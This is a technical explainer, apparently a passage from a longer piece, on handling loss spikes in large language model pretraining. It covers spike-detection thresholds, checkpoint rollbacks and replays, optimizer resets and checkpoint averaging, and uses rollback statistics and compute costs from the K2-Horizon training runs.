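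For the large *K2-Horizon* model, the monitor ran every 30 minutes and read the last 35 minutes of losses. It rewound the run if it found 10 consecutive steps with every loss above 0.97 and at least one above 1.2. The five-minute overlap between readings ensured that at least one reading contained all 10 steps, provided they took less than five minutes. A more sensitive test used 5 steps, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, and only notified the engineers.

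With a baseline of 0.89 and the noise level from the example, the floor of 0.97 corresponds to about $z = 7$ and the peak of 1.2 to about $z = 26$. The table applies both tests to five cases. The first and last come from the actual run, and the other three are hypothetical.

| Course of the loss | Approximate peak $z$ | Notification | Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 1.07 | 15 | No | No |
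| Permanent rise to 0.93 | 3 | No | No |
| Permanent rise to 1.10 | 18 | Yes | No |
| Nine steps at 5.0, then recovery | 340 | Yes | No |
| Rise to 5.4, with 151 steps above 2 | 375 | Yes | Yes |

The single-step spike fails both conditions for a rewind. Any 10-step window that contains it also contains nine ordinary losses near 0.89, which are below the floor, and the spike's peak of 1.07 is under 1.2. The excursion to 5.4 meets both conditions in any 10-step window where the loss stays above 2.

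The hypothetical cases show the rule's drawbacks. Nine steps at a loss of 5 do not trigger a rewind, even if they changed the weights a lot. A permanent rise to 1.10 triggers only a notification, although it would be a serious loss of quality for a model at this stage. Neither test detects a small permanent rise of the kind Marin's engineers saw. Engineers therefore still had to watch the run, and five of its 40 rollbacks did not follow a spike episode.

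### Why fixed thresholds go out of date

Because the thresholds are absolute losses, they need retuning if the range of normal losses shifts, as the K2 Team warns. They would not have worked at the beginning of the first phase, when the loss was still far above 1.2 and every window would have triggered a rewind.

A change of data can have the same effect. In the second phase, which used a new mixture of texts, the loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps, fell to 1.01 by step 50,000, and averaged 0.98 over the last 1,000 steps. Healthy losses were therefore above the old floor of 0.97 for most of the phase. If the team had left the thresholds unchanged, the condition that excludes brief spikes would have been met almost all the time, and a single step above 1.2 could have triggered a rewind. The notification test would have fired almost continuously.

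The same thresholds become too lax when the normal loss falls. During the later training stages on longer texts, the large model's loss fell from 0.81 to 0.41. It would then have had to more than double to reach the floor of 0.97, so even a long and damaging spike to 0.9 would not have caused a notification.

A threshold relative to the recent median would adjust by itself, but not immediately. If the rolling window had carried over from the first phase, a loss of 1.10 against the old average of 0.88 would have scored about $z = 18$, and healthy steps would have registered as a spike until the new losses filled more than half of the window. Engineers who know the data is about to change can clear the window or pause the automatic rewinds. They can't do this in advance for an unplanned change, such as the badly shuffled data in Marin's run. A rewind would not have helped in that run anyway,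 because the model was fine and the same texts would have come up again.

### Whether the gradient norm gives a warning

If engineers could predict a loss spike from some other measurement, they would not have to choose between waiting and rewinding. The gradient norm is an obvious candidate because training programs already compute it for clipping. *SPAM* (2025) found that gradients in models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters were small for most of training but suddenly became extremely large when the loss jumped, so the gradient spikes provided no advance warning. The jumps in loss were also mild, and none led to divergence.

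To test whether spikes give advance warning, the K2 Team modelled the probability that a spike begins at a given step as a function of the gradient norm in the preceding steps. Because spikes often cluster, the model also controlled for the time since the last spike or restart and the number of recent spikes. Only the gradient norm in the last ten steps clearly predicted a spike. For each standard deviation of elevation in the log gradient norm over those steps, the odds of a spike rose by a factor of 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Elevated norms 11 to 100 steps before a spike added no measurable predictive power.

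Spikes are so rare that an alarm triggered when the norm is three standard deviations above normal would nearly always be false. The finished model's history contains 83 episodes in the 210,000 steps of the first phase, or about one in 2,500 steps. At three standard deviations, the odds are $1.9^3 \approx 6.9$ times as high, which brings the probability of a spike at the next step to about one in 370. It would still be below 1% if the 184 episodes on discarded branches were included.

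The true warnings would come too late to help much. Ten steps is far less than the interval between checkpoints, and a monitor that runs every 30 minutes would usually detect the spike only after it had started. The team also suspects that the rise in the norm is the start of the spike rather than an independent warning. An engineer can't use such a late signal, though automatic clipping can because it acts within the step.

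### False alarms and late alarms

A late alarm usually wastes computing time but does not harm the final model, because the rewind discards everything since the chosen checkpoint. The K2-Horizon monitor checks every 30 minutes, so it could be about half an hour late. A problem that goes unnoticed for days is more dangerous, because by then the program may have deleted the last good checkpoint and kept only much older ones.

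A rewind triggered by a false alarm discards healthy training, about 125 steps on average with the K2 Team's checkpoints. If an unusually difficult batch pushed the loss over the threshold, it may do so again on the replay and trigger another rewind. The team deliberately set no limit on how often the K2-Horizon monitor could return to the same checkpoint, so that repeated failures would draw an engineer's attention. Rewinds have a stricter test than notifications because a needless message takes only a minute to dismiss.

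Measurements other than the training loss can help engineers decide after a notification. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) compared several monitors on runs that the researchers deliberately degraded by duplicating data, raising the learning rate or changing the kind of text. The loss on held-out text, which the model does not train on, rose more than three standard deviations above normal within 10 steps in two of the three cases and within 20 to 30 steps in the other. It gave no false alarms on the healthy runs. Monitors based on the model's internal activations took 10 to 60 steps to detect the degradation, and in the preplanned version of the test they raised false alarms on all three healthy runs.

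Those false alarms occurred even though the thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations from normal. Healthy runs that started from different random seeds differed from one another by more than the noise within each run, so a threshold set on some runs did not fit another. The experiment had only three runs and tested lasting faults instead of sudden spikes, so it can't establish how well held-out loss would work on a spike in a large model. It does support checking held-out loss before a rewind, especially when the training loss has risen because the data changed.

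Benchmark scores are a less reliable guide. During a later stage of training, the 3.7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model lost about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 15 on the mathematics test GSM8K, with no spike in the loss. By the next evaluation, both scores were higher than before the drop, so a rewind would have been a mistake. Scores can also fall for reasons that have little to do with ability. *K2-V2* attributes unstable GSM8K results partly to changes in the format of the model's answers, which the scoring program then failed to read.

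## Choosing the checkpoint and what to change before the replay

An older checkpoint discards more training but is more likely to predate the trouble. Changing the data or settings before the replay may prevent a second spike, but it can slow learning, and it affects what engineers can conclude if the replay runs smoothly.

### How far back to go

The simplest choice is the latest checkpoint saved before the spike. In the large *K2-Horizon* run, the loss monitor resumed training from the last checkpoint at or before the first step it flagged. With checkpoints 250 steps apart, about one spike in six comes fewer than 40 steps after the latest checkpoint.

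A checkpoint that close may not help. Late in the first phase, the loss jumped near step 199,555, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Across ten such resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within the next four steps. The team then rolled back to step 196,000, and the run passed the same point without a spike. New spikes followed near steps 199,860 and 199,900. The run got stuck again near step 200,520, and it resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past that stretch.

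The two checkpoints that failed were only about 38 and 20 steps before the spikes. The model may already have been unstable when they were saved, or the replays may have been too short to depart from the original run. After the rollback to step 196,000, four later resumes at step 199,500 also got past the point where the loss had spiked. If they started from the new checkpoint saved during the replay and read the same batches as before, those batches can't have caused the spike by themselves.

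A second option is to go back a fixed distance, as Google's engineers did with PaLM when they resumed from roughly 100 steps before each spike. A team with checkpoints every 250 steps could use the latest one that is at least 100 steps older than the spike. This would discard 225 steps on average instead of 125. It would have ruled out both checkpoints where the K2-Horizon run got stuck and selected steps 199,250 and 200,250 instead, though nobody knows whether those would have worked. The right distance depends on how long the problem takes to develop, which engineers don't know without a diagnosis.

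The third option is to choose the checkpoint by an internal signal, as Meta's engineers did with OPT-175B's loss scalar. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* suggests another signal, rounding error in the final layer, which grew by orders of magnitude before the loss diverged in small models trained for a very long time. A team that logged this error could return to a checkpoint from before it began to grow. But if the optimizer's settings cause the growth, the replay will probably produce it again, so a deeper rollback would only delay the divergence.

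### Why an unchanged replay can differ

The simplest replay uses the same checkpoint and data, with nothing changed. It may still avoid the spike, because on most large clusters the second pass isn't an exact copy of the first.

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can affect a sum. In bf16, the numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, and 257 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 twice therefore has no effect, while adding the two ones first does:

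$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

The K2-Horizon run added up its gradients in fp32, which has much finer steps, but the same thing happens there on a smaller scale.

A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel threads and then combines their partial results in an order that can change from one pass to the next. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists two other sources of variation in deep learning software. In atomic operations, threads add to the same place in memory one at a time, in whatever order they arrive. With autotuning, the program chooses among several algorithms for the same calculation, and may choose differently after a relaunch. Moving to other machines adds more variation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), which concerns auditors who repeat someone else's training run, explains that GPU models have different numbers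 of computing units, so programs divide the work differently on each model, which changes the order of the sums.

These differences start tiny, but training can amplify them. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight in a network's first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from -0.0066514308 to -0.0066514313. With everything else identical, this change produced substantially different trained models.

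Suppose two replays differ by one part in a hundred million, and the difference grows by 10% per step. This rate is invented, and the real one varies with the model and the stage of training. The difference would reach 1% after about 145 steps, but after 38 steps it would still be less than one part in a million. This shows why a replay from a nearby checkpoint tends to hit the same spike, while one from thousands of steps earlier may reach that point with noticeably different weights. The K2-Horizon replays fit this pattern. Those from step 199,500 usually spiked around the same step, though the exact step varied and one attempt got past it without spiking.

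A team can force its program to add numbers in a fixed order, but this usually slows it down. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes 1,000 repeated trainings of a small network for graph data, each of which ended with different weights. A deterministic version took 0.48 seconds per training instead of 0.18. The slowdown could be different for a large language model, because most of its computing time goes to other operations.

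If an unchanged replay runs smoothly, the checkpoint and the data did not make the spike inevitable. It may have depended on rounding or on a brief hardware fault that did not recur. If the replay spikes again at nearly the same step, a brief fault becomes unlikely, and engineers have reason to restart from an earlier checkpoint or change something before the next replay.

### Changing the data, the learning rate, the clipping or the optimizer state

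Skipping data prevents a repeat of the spike if the skipped batches were harmful. The run loses little by this, since it has plenty of data and the team can train on the skipped batches later. But the BigScience trials suggested that skipping may help because it changes the sequence of updates. If a team leaves out 300 batches, the model trains on every later batch 300 steps earlier. A later section describes experiments that test this explanation.

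A narrower change is to leave out individual tokens. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* reports that masking the highest-loss tokens, as little as 0.2% of the total, removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well. Tokens that the model predicts badly are often those it can learn most from, so masking them is a poor general remedy even when it removes the spikes.

Lowering the learning rate makes every update smaller, so the weights are less likely to overshoot in a steep part of the loss landscape. The cost is slower learning for as long as the lower rate lasts. In AdamW, a lower rate also weakens weight decay, because the program multiplies the decay coefficient $\lambda$ by the learning rate $\eta$ at each step. The number of steps over which weight decay makes the model forget its old weights is roughly

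$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}$$

With the K2-Horizon settings, $\eta = 0.00014$ and $\lambda = 0.073$, this is about 98,000 steps. Halving the learning rate doubles it to about 196,000, nearly the length of the whole first phase. A smooth replay at a lower rate suggests that update size mattered, but it doesn't explain why a rate that had worked for weeks became too high. The weaker decay may also have had an effect.

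A lower clipping threshold limits how much one very large gradient can influence Adam's averages. It adds no computing time, but it also reduces the influence of unusual batches that would have been useful. Clipping can prevent a repeat only if large gradients help to cause the spike, and it doesn't repair weights that have already moved to a bad place. If it works, the engineers know that large gradients were involved, but not where those gradients came from or whether they were the first stage of the spike, as the K2 Team suspects they were in its own run.

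Resetting the optimizer state removes whatever past gradients have left in Adam's two averages. A checkpoint from before the spike already has averages from before the spike, so a further reset helps only if they had gone wrong even earlier. It also makes the first steps risky. After a full reset, the first update to each weight is

$$-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_1}{\sqrt{\hat v_1}} = -\alpha\,\frac{g_1}{|g_1|}$$

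if we ignore the tiny constant $\epsilon$. Every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the full learning rate, in a direction that depends on a single batch. In ordinary training, positive and negative gradients partly cancel in the first average, so most updates are smaller. If the program clears the averages but keeps the old step count, Adam's early correction no longer works. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first update is then more than three times the learning rate.

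For this reason, teams usually warm up the learning rate again after a reset, as the K2 Team did for its second phase. The warmup roughly halves the average rate while it lasts, so if the run stays smooth, either the reset or the lower rate may be responsible.

### Skipping the update and retrying the data

Ant Group's Ling Team responded to many spikes without loading a checkpoint. *Every FLOP Counts* attributes spikes mostly to particular combinations of data and optimizer state, which implies that the same text may be harmless at another point in training. The program therefore skips the update, as described earlier, and saves the batch. A full-size batch held 8,960 sequences of up to about 4,000 tokens each.

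The report gives two versions of what happens next. In one, the program scatters the saved data at random among later batches, and in the other, it retries the step. If the program immediately retries the same batch with the same weights, the loss should be almost the same unless a faulty processor caused the spike. The Ling Team mentions malfunctioning accelerators as a possible cause, and an immediate retry could reveal one. If the data instead returns in later batches, the model has changed and the data is mixed with other text. If the loss doesn't spike this time, the text doesn't cause a spike under all conditions, but the engineers can't tell whether the model's state or the other text made the difference.

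Lowering the learning rate, which the program does when a spike persists, is a weaker response than skipping the update. A lower rate reduces how far the weights move, but the unusual gradient still enters both of Adam's averages at full strength and affects the updates for many steps afterwards. Skipping the update leaves the averages unchanged. But the model learns nothing from data whose updates are always skipped, so the team eventually has to train on that data or discard it.

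The Ling Team found that training loss improved and benchmark gains became steadier after it introduced the mechanism. It calls the strategy relatively effective compared with leaving spikes alone, but that comparison doesn't include rewinding. The team also used a distributed training method that excludes processors with abnormal updates from the shared average, which could have suppressed some spikes before the skipping mechanism had to act.

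### Resuming from an average of checkpoints

Researchers at ByteDance tried resuming from a mixture of several checkpoints instead of choosing one. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method, which averages the weights of $N$ checkpoints from the same run:

$$M_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i$$

Collapses of large models are too expensive to study directly, so the researchers provoked one in a small mixture-of-experts model with 3.3 billion parameters, 330 million of which were used for each token. They set the learning rate extremely high, at 0.006, and the loss spiked and did not return to its earlier course. They then averaged three checkpoints from before the collapse and resumed training from the result. The new run passed the point of the spike and continued along the original trajectory.

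To explain why averaging helps, the researchers approximate the loss near its minimum by a bowl. For a single weight at distance $\delta$ from its best value, with curvature $h$, the extra loss is

$$L - L^* \approx \tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$$

Suppose the weight is at $+1.0$ in one checkpoint and at $-0.8$ in the next. The extra losses are $0.50h$ and $0.32h$, but at the average position, $0.1$, the extra loss is only $0.005h$. This can happen when the learning rate is too high and the weights bounce from one side of the bowl to the other. If the weight is instead drifting steadily, from $+0.8$ to $+1.0$, the average is $0.9$ and the extra loss is $0.405h$, which is worse than using the earlier checkpoint. Averaging therefore suits a run that is bouncing, as the experiment's probably was, better than one in which some quantity has been growing for a long time.

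Merging checkpoints also has an effect similar to lowering the learning rate. The ByteDance researchers continued training a larger model for 250 billion tokens, once at a constant learning rate and once with a declining one. Averages of the constant-rate checkpoints performed about as well as the model with the declining rate, and better early on. At the end of its large run, the K2 Team averaged four checkpoints taken 1,500 steps apart instead of gradually lowering the learning rate.

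In the collapse experiment, the researchers compared the merged run only with the original one, so the result can't separate these effects from ordinary rewinding. Resuming from just one of the three checkpoints might also have avoided the spike, but they did not test this. Averaging weights also doesn't produce an optimizer state. The team has to average Adam's running averages too, take them from one checkpoint, or restart them from zero, and this choice could affect the result.

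In the researchers' benchmark tests, the best spacing between merged checkpoints grew with model size. For a model with 100 billion parameters, they recommend a spacing of about 80 billion tokens, or nearly 2,400 steps at K2-Horizon's batch size. A team that deletes most old checkpoints might not have three suitable ones. Merging can also hurt performance early in training. At 204 billion tokens, averages of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart scored below the unmerged model, probably because the older weights were still changing quickly.

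### Resetting Adam's averages at regular intervals

*SPAM* describes an optimizer that tries to make rewinds unnecessary. It is a version of Adam that resets both running averages every 500 steps, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and then warms the learning rate up again over 150 steps. Between resets, it clips the gradient of each weight separately. If the squared gradient $g^2$ is more than $\theta = 5000$ times the second-moment estimate $v$, the program replaces the gradient with

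$$g' = \operatorname{sign}(g)\,\sqrt{\theta v}$$

This threshold is about 71 times the weight's typical gradient, so SPAM affects only extreme outliers and leaves the other weights' gradients unchanged. Ordinary clipping scales down every weight's gradient when a few are enormous, which almost erases the signal for all the others.

The researchers simulated an outlier's effect on Adam by drawing random gradients around 0.1 and inserting a single value of 10. The first average took about 50 steps to recover, and the second was still affected after more than 200. An inflated second average makes updates smaller, so the likely harm is slow learning over hundreds of steps. The researchers attribute the long recovery partly to the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999. In runs with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, such as K2-Horizon and OPT-175B, an outlier's contribution to the second average halves about every 14 steps,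 so there would be less for a reset to remove.

They then trained models of four sizes on web text, trying several learning rates for each optimizer. The table shows perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Adam | Adam with ordinary norm clipping | SPAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 34.09 | 33.33 | 30.46 |
| 130 million | 24.91 | 24.88 | 23.36 |
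| 350 million | 18.77 | 18.51 | 17.42 |
| 1 billion | 16.13 | 15.22 | 14.66 |

Most large runs already use norm clipping, so it is the fairest baseline for SPAM. For the largest model, SPAM lowered the loss from about 2.72 with norm clipping to 2.69. In tests on the 130-million-parameter model, resetting more or less often than every 500 steps made the results worse. Performance also dropped sharply without the warmup, as the calculation of the first update after a reset would suggest.

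These results are about learning speed, since none of the runs diverged. The largest model trained on 11.6 billion tokens, a number K2-Horizon's large model processed in about 350 steps. The experiment didn't test resetting the averages to rescue a run that had already spiked, so it gives little guidance on whether to clear the optimizer state when rewinding.

### Changing the data and the learning rate together

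Under time pressure, a team may want to change several things at once to make a second failure less likely. The run from the first section spikes at step 1,140 and has a checkpoint at step 1,000. Suppose the engineers resume from that checkpoint, skip the batches around the spike and halve the learning rate, and the replay runs smoothly. The table lists five possible explanations of the original spike and what each implies for four replays.

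| Explanation of the spike | No change | Skip only | Lower rate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The batches are harmful at either rate | Spike | Smooth | Spike | Smooth |
| The rate is too high, whatever the data | Spike | Spike | Smooth | Smooth |
| The batches are harmful only at the full rate | Spike | Smooth | Smooth | Smooth |
| The batches are harmful at either rate, and the full rate is too high for any data | Spike | Spike | Spike | Smooth |
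| Rounding or a brief hardware fault | Smooth | Smooth | Smooth | Smooth |

The engineers have seen only the result in the last column, which is the same for every explanation. If they gave each explanation a 20% chance before the replay, they should still do so afterwards. They can't conclude that the data was bad, that the learning rate was too high, or even that either change was necessary.

To tell the explanations apart, they would have to run the other three replays from the same checkpoint. If each runs to step 1,200, that is 600 extra steps, or about 20 billion tokens at K2-Horizon's batch size. Even then, a useless change could appear to work by chance. Of the six K2-Horizon attempts that reached step 199,538, one got through with no known change. If an unchanged replay has a one-in-six chance of running smoothly, so does a replay with a useless change. Requiring two smooth replays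 in a row would reduce that chance to one in 36.

Making one change at a time takes less compute. The engineers could skip the batches first and lower the learning rate only if the spike returns. If skipping is enough, they keep the full learning rate and, unless the replay succeeded by chance, can rule out the second and fourth explanations without any extra replays. If the run spikes again and then succeeds with both changes, those two explanations are the most likely. The Ling Team's program similarly retries the data before it lowers the rate.

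Choosing a different checkpoint is also a change. Restarting from an older checkpoint was apparently enough to get the K2-Horizon run past its problem near step 199,538. If the team had also skipped data or lowered the learning rate during that rollback, it could easily have credited the wrong change.

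## How often rewinding works and what it costs

A rewind works in a narrow sense if the replay gets past the step where the loss spiked, and in a broader sense if the run then stays stable. Few teams publish enough data to judge either, but *K2-Horizon* gives spike and rollback counts for all six of the K2 Team's models, including spikes on discarded branches.

### Rollbacks in six training runs

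The team trained the largest model (375 billion parameters) in two phases, which have separate rows in the table. They counted any rewind of more than 250 steps as a rollback, whatever triggered it.

| Model | Steps | Spikes on accepted trajectory | Spikes on erased branches | Share on erased branches | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
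| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3% | 91% | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 0.4% | 46% | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 21% | 43% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 52% | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 9% | 67% | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 49% | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 62% | 11 | 3,761 |

The 375B run had 40 rollbacks, 35 of which followed a spike. Its rate was 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps in the first phase and 4.6 in the second. The 7B run had 3.9 per 100,000 steps, and the other four had at most 1.2. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the 7B run's rate was more than three times the 32B run's. The drop between the two phases of the 375B run is hard to interpret because the team changed the data and discarded the optimizer state at the same time.

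All six runs finished, so rewinding worked well enough to complete them, though BigScience's 104-billion-parameter trials show that this isn't guaranteed. The team's standard response to a spike was to restart from the latest checkpoint, but *K2-Horizon* does not give the number of restarts during pre-training, so it is harder to tell how often a single rewind was enough. The 222 spikes on the large model's erased branches don't reveal the number of restarts, because one rollback can erase several spikes and the same spike can return in many replays.

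### Whether the replays used the same data

If the team skipped data when it rewound, the missing batches could explain a smooth replay. *K2-Horizon* does not say outright whether the 375B run kept its data order, but several details suggest that it did.

The clearest evidence that the runs didn't skip batches after rewinding comes from the smaller 7B and 32B models, which saw the same batches at every step even though one run had 43 rollbacks and the other 13. If either run had skipped batches after a spike, the two would have been out of step from then on. The team also distinguishes automatic restarts from interventions, which it defines as deliberate changes to a run's configuration, data or code, and it mentions no skipped batches in any of the six runs. The 375B run probably didn't skip batches either, so its record mostly shows what rewinding achieves when nothing else changes.

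The 7B and 32B models trained on identical data, but the 7B model had 403 spikes on its accepted trajectory and the 32B model had 100. The 3.7B and 36B models, which shared a different data order, had 225 and 30. A batch that causes a spike in one model therefore often doesn't in another. These models differ in learning rate and architecture as well as size, so it's unclear what made some of them more sensitive.

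### The spikes near step 199,500

The difficult stretch near step 199,500 began when the loss jumped to about 18, about 10,000 steps before the end of the first phase. The table lists the attempts to get past it, in order.

| Resumed from step | Result |
|---|---|
| 199,500, ten times | Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542 |
| 196,000 | The replay passed these steps without a spike |
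| 199,500, four more times | All four attempts passed these steps without a spike |
| 200,500, more than forty times | No attempt got the run past a spike near step 200,520 |
| 200,000 | The run got past this stretch |

The rollback to step 196,000 fixed the original problem but did not make the run stable. It discarded about 3,500 steps of training, and the next spike came near step 199,860, only about 320 steps past the point where the run had been stuck.

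The monitor kept returning to the same checkpoint because it always chose the last one before the spike. With checkpoints 250 steps apart, any spike from step 199,500 to step 199,749 sends the run back to step 199,500. This rule only ensures that the checkpoint is complete and was saved before the detected spike. The model in it may already be close to spiking again, even though *K2-V2* calls such a checkpoint "known-good".

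Repeated attempts from one checkpoint start with the same weights, the same optimizer averages and probably the same upcoming batches, so they are not independent trials. *SOLAR* (2026) shows how similar two attempts can be. It describes a program, tested on models with up to 1 billion parameters, that adjusts the learning rate during training and rewinds automatically after a failure. The researchers provoked a failure by raising the learning rate eightfold, then restored the weights, optimizer state, random-number generators and data position. Training used identical samples and followed the original trajectory to within 0.0000003. The program is designed not to restore the state of the part that chooses the learning rate, so a failure can affect later learning rates.

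The K2 Team's replays were not exact copies, since the spike began at slightly different steps and one attempt passed step 199,542 without spiking. *K2-Horizon* doesn't say how that attempt ended, but the team still had to roll back afterwards. Suppose each attempt from step 200,500 had also had an independent one-in-six chance of success. The probability of forty failures in a row would have been

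$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{40} \approx 0.0007$$

or about one in 1,500. The chance of success must have been much lower there, or the attempts must have shared a problem that small differences in rounding couldn't remove.

An engineer can recognize such a problem long before the fortieth attempt. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a checkpoint always leads to a spike, and that otherwise each replay has a 50% chance of avoiding the spike. After three failures, the odds are eight to one that it always does, so a fourth unchanged replay is unlikely to help. Both figures are invented, but the odds rise quickly for any reasonable choice.

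The attempts from step 199,500 are better evidence of a faulty checkpoint, if the four later ones loaded the new checkpoint saved during the replay from step 196,000. Five of the six attempts from the old checkpoint spiked, and none of the four from the new one did. If attempts from either checkpoint had been equally likely to spike, the chance of all five spikes falling among the first six attempts would have been only about 1 in 42.

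This suggests that something in the old checkpoint's weights or optimizer averages made the spike likely. The fault may have been present at step 196,000 too, but it didn't develop in the same way the second time. Other spikes soon returned, which suggests that the run was still fragile or that the data in this stretch was unusually difficult for it.

The episode also affects the totals in the first table. If nearly all the attempts from step 200,500 ended in a spike, this stretch of about 1,000 steps accounts for roughly a quarter of the 184 spikes on first-phase erased branches. It may also account for six of the 29 rollbacks: the two deeper ones to steps 196,000 and 200,000, and the four later returns to step 199,500 if they followed the spikes near steps 199,860 and 199,900. The 69% figure therefore measures how often the run spiked, including during replays, not how many separate problems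 it had.

### When the spikes came

*K2-V2*, the report on the earlier 70-billion-parameter model, describes a severe spike near step 464,000 of 1.25 million. The monitor detected it, restarted the run and notified the engineers. *K2-V2* doesn't report whether the replay spiked again or how many rewinds the run needed in total.

The vast majority of that model's spikes fell in the first 40% of training, and they were most frequent in the first 20%. In five of the six K2-Horizon models, spikes continued much later. The share of spikes in the first 40% of steps ranged from 43% to 67% across these five models, compared with 40% if spikes were spread evenly over a run.

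The K2 Team suspects that the learning-rate schedule explains the difference. *K2-V2* used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate from early in the run. Without the warmup and a small minimum rate at the end, the formula is

$$\eta(t) = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps. At step 464,000, the learning rate was still about 70% of its peak, but four-fifths of the way through the run it was only about 10%. The five larger K2-Horizon models kept the peak rate throughout pre-training. The 0.9B model had a cosine schedule, and 91% of its spikes fell in the first 40% of the run.

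The 32B model is the closest match to *K2-V2*. Both are dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and both had a peak learning rate of 0.00015. Weight decay also reduced the influence of old weights over a similar timescale, about 10% of the 32B run and 11% of the *K2-V2* run. But only 52% of the 32B model's spikes came in the first 40% of training. The schedule isn't the only possible explanation, because the 32B run also used batches twice as large, a different normalization method and much more synthetic text. To test the schedule's effect, the team would have to train one model twice and change only the schedule.

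During the large model's later training on longer texts, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak in the first of four stages and stayed there. The accepted trajectory had 12 spikes in 57,000 steps, and the 10 in the second and third stages barely passed the threshold. Training had 30 restarts and three rollbacks, the longest of which was 1,249 steps.

The K2 Team describes these interruptions as far milder than those in pre-training. The spikes were smaller and the rollbacks shallower, but rollbacks were not less frequent. Three rollbacks in 57,000 steps is a rate of 5.3 per 100,000, slightly higher than the 4.6 in the second phase of pre-training. Three cases are too few for that difference to mean much, but the rates don't show that the lower learning rate made rollbacks less frequent.

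### What the discarded training cost

The cost of a rollback in tokens is the number of discarded steps times the batch size. For the large model's deepest rollback in pre-training, at 33.6 million tokens per step, this is

$$4{,}217 \times 33.6 \text{ million} \approx 142 \text{ billion tokens}$$

That is about 0.9% of the 15.1 trillion pre-training tokens. The run has to repeat this much training to return to the same step, but it loses no data because the replay uses the text again.

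The 7B model's deepest rollback went back much further, by 22,124 steps. At 19.9 million tokens per step, that is 441 billion tokens, or 2% of its run. But each token takes less computation in a smaller model. A common estimate is six arithmetic operations per token for each weight the model uses. The large model uses about 23.6 billion weights for each token, and the 7B model about 6.9 billion:

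$$6 \times 23.6\text{ billion} \times 142\text{ billion} \approx 2.0 \times 10^{22}$$

$$6 \times 6.9\text{ billion} \times 441\text{ billion} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{22}$$

The two rollbacks thus discarded nearly the same amount of computation. Assuming each GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, the large model's deepest rollback discarded about 14,000 GPU-hours of work. A cluster of a thousand GPUs would need about 14 hours to repeat it.

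*K2-Horizon* does not report the total amount of discarded training, in steps, tokens or GPU-hours. Its figures do allow a rough range for the 40 rollbacks. The depths of five are known at least approximately:

| Rollback in the 375B run | Steps discarded | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest in phase 1 | 4,217 | 142 billion |
| Deepest in phase 2 | 3,761 | 126 billion |
| To step 196,000 | At least 3,500 | At least 117 billion |
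| To step 82,000, after the spike at step 84,114 | 2,547 | 85 billion |
| To step 200,000 | At least 500 | At least 17 billion |

Each of the other 35 discarded more than 250 steps. The total discarded is therefore at least about 23,000 steps, or 5% of pre-training. If every rollback had been as deep as the deepest one in its phase, the total would be about 164,000 steps, or 36%. The true number is probably nearer the lower end, since the rollbacks are unlikely to have all been that deep. Other researchers could calculate it from the training logs, which the team has published.

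Restarts add to this total, but each one discards little. Forty attempts from step 200,500 that each stopped about 20 steps later would have used 800 steps, or 27 billion tokens, less than a fifth of the tokens lost in the deepest rollback. They may have taken more time than this suggests. The monitor checked the loss every 30 minutes and could restart the run only once per check, so if it triggered all forty restarts, they took nearly 20 hours or longer. Token counts also omit the time needed to relaunch the program and load the checkpoint.

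Saving checkpoints takes time even if the loss never spikes. In *SOLAR*, keeping two recent checkpoints and saving a new one every 1,000 steps added 0.59% to the training time of the 1-billion-parameter model. The percentage may differ for a larger model trained on thousands of GPUs.

Waiting too long to roll back can waste more compute than restarts or rollbacks. *LLM360 K2*, the report on the older 65-billion-parameter model, mentions two major spikes that led to rollbacks. LLM360, which built the model, gives their lengths on the page where it published the spike checkpoints. The first spike began after checkpoint 160 and lasted for more than 34 checkpoints before the team rolled back. The second came at checkpoint 186 of the replay and lasted about eight checkpoints.

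The team divided 1.4 trillion tokens into 360 parts and saved a checkpoint after each one, so the checkpoints were about 3.9 billion tokens apart. The first branch therefore used about 132 billion tokens and the second about 31 billion, together nearly 12% of the main training stage for only two rewinds. The replay trained normally for about 100 billion tokens before the second spike, which came after the point of the first spike but before the end of the stretch that the discarded branch had covered.

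### How a discarded branch would have ended

Engineers can't tell from a single run whether a rewind was worthwhile, because the run follows only one branch and they can't compare the final model with the one they would have had without rewinding. Even if the loss stays normal on the new branch, the old one might have recovered too.

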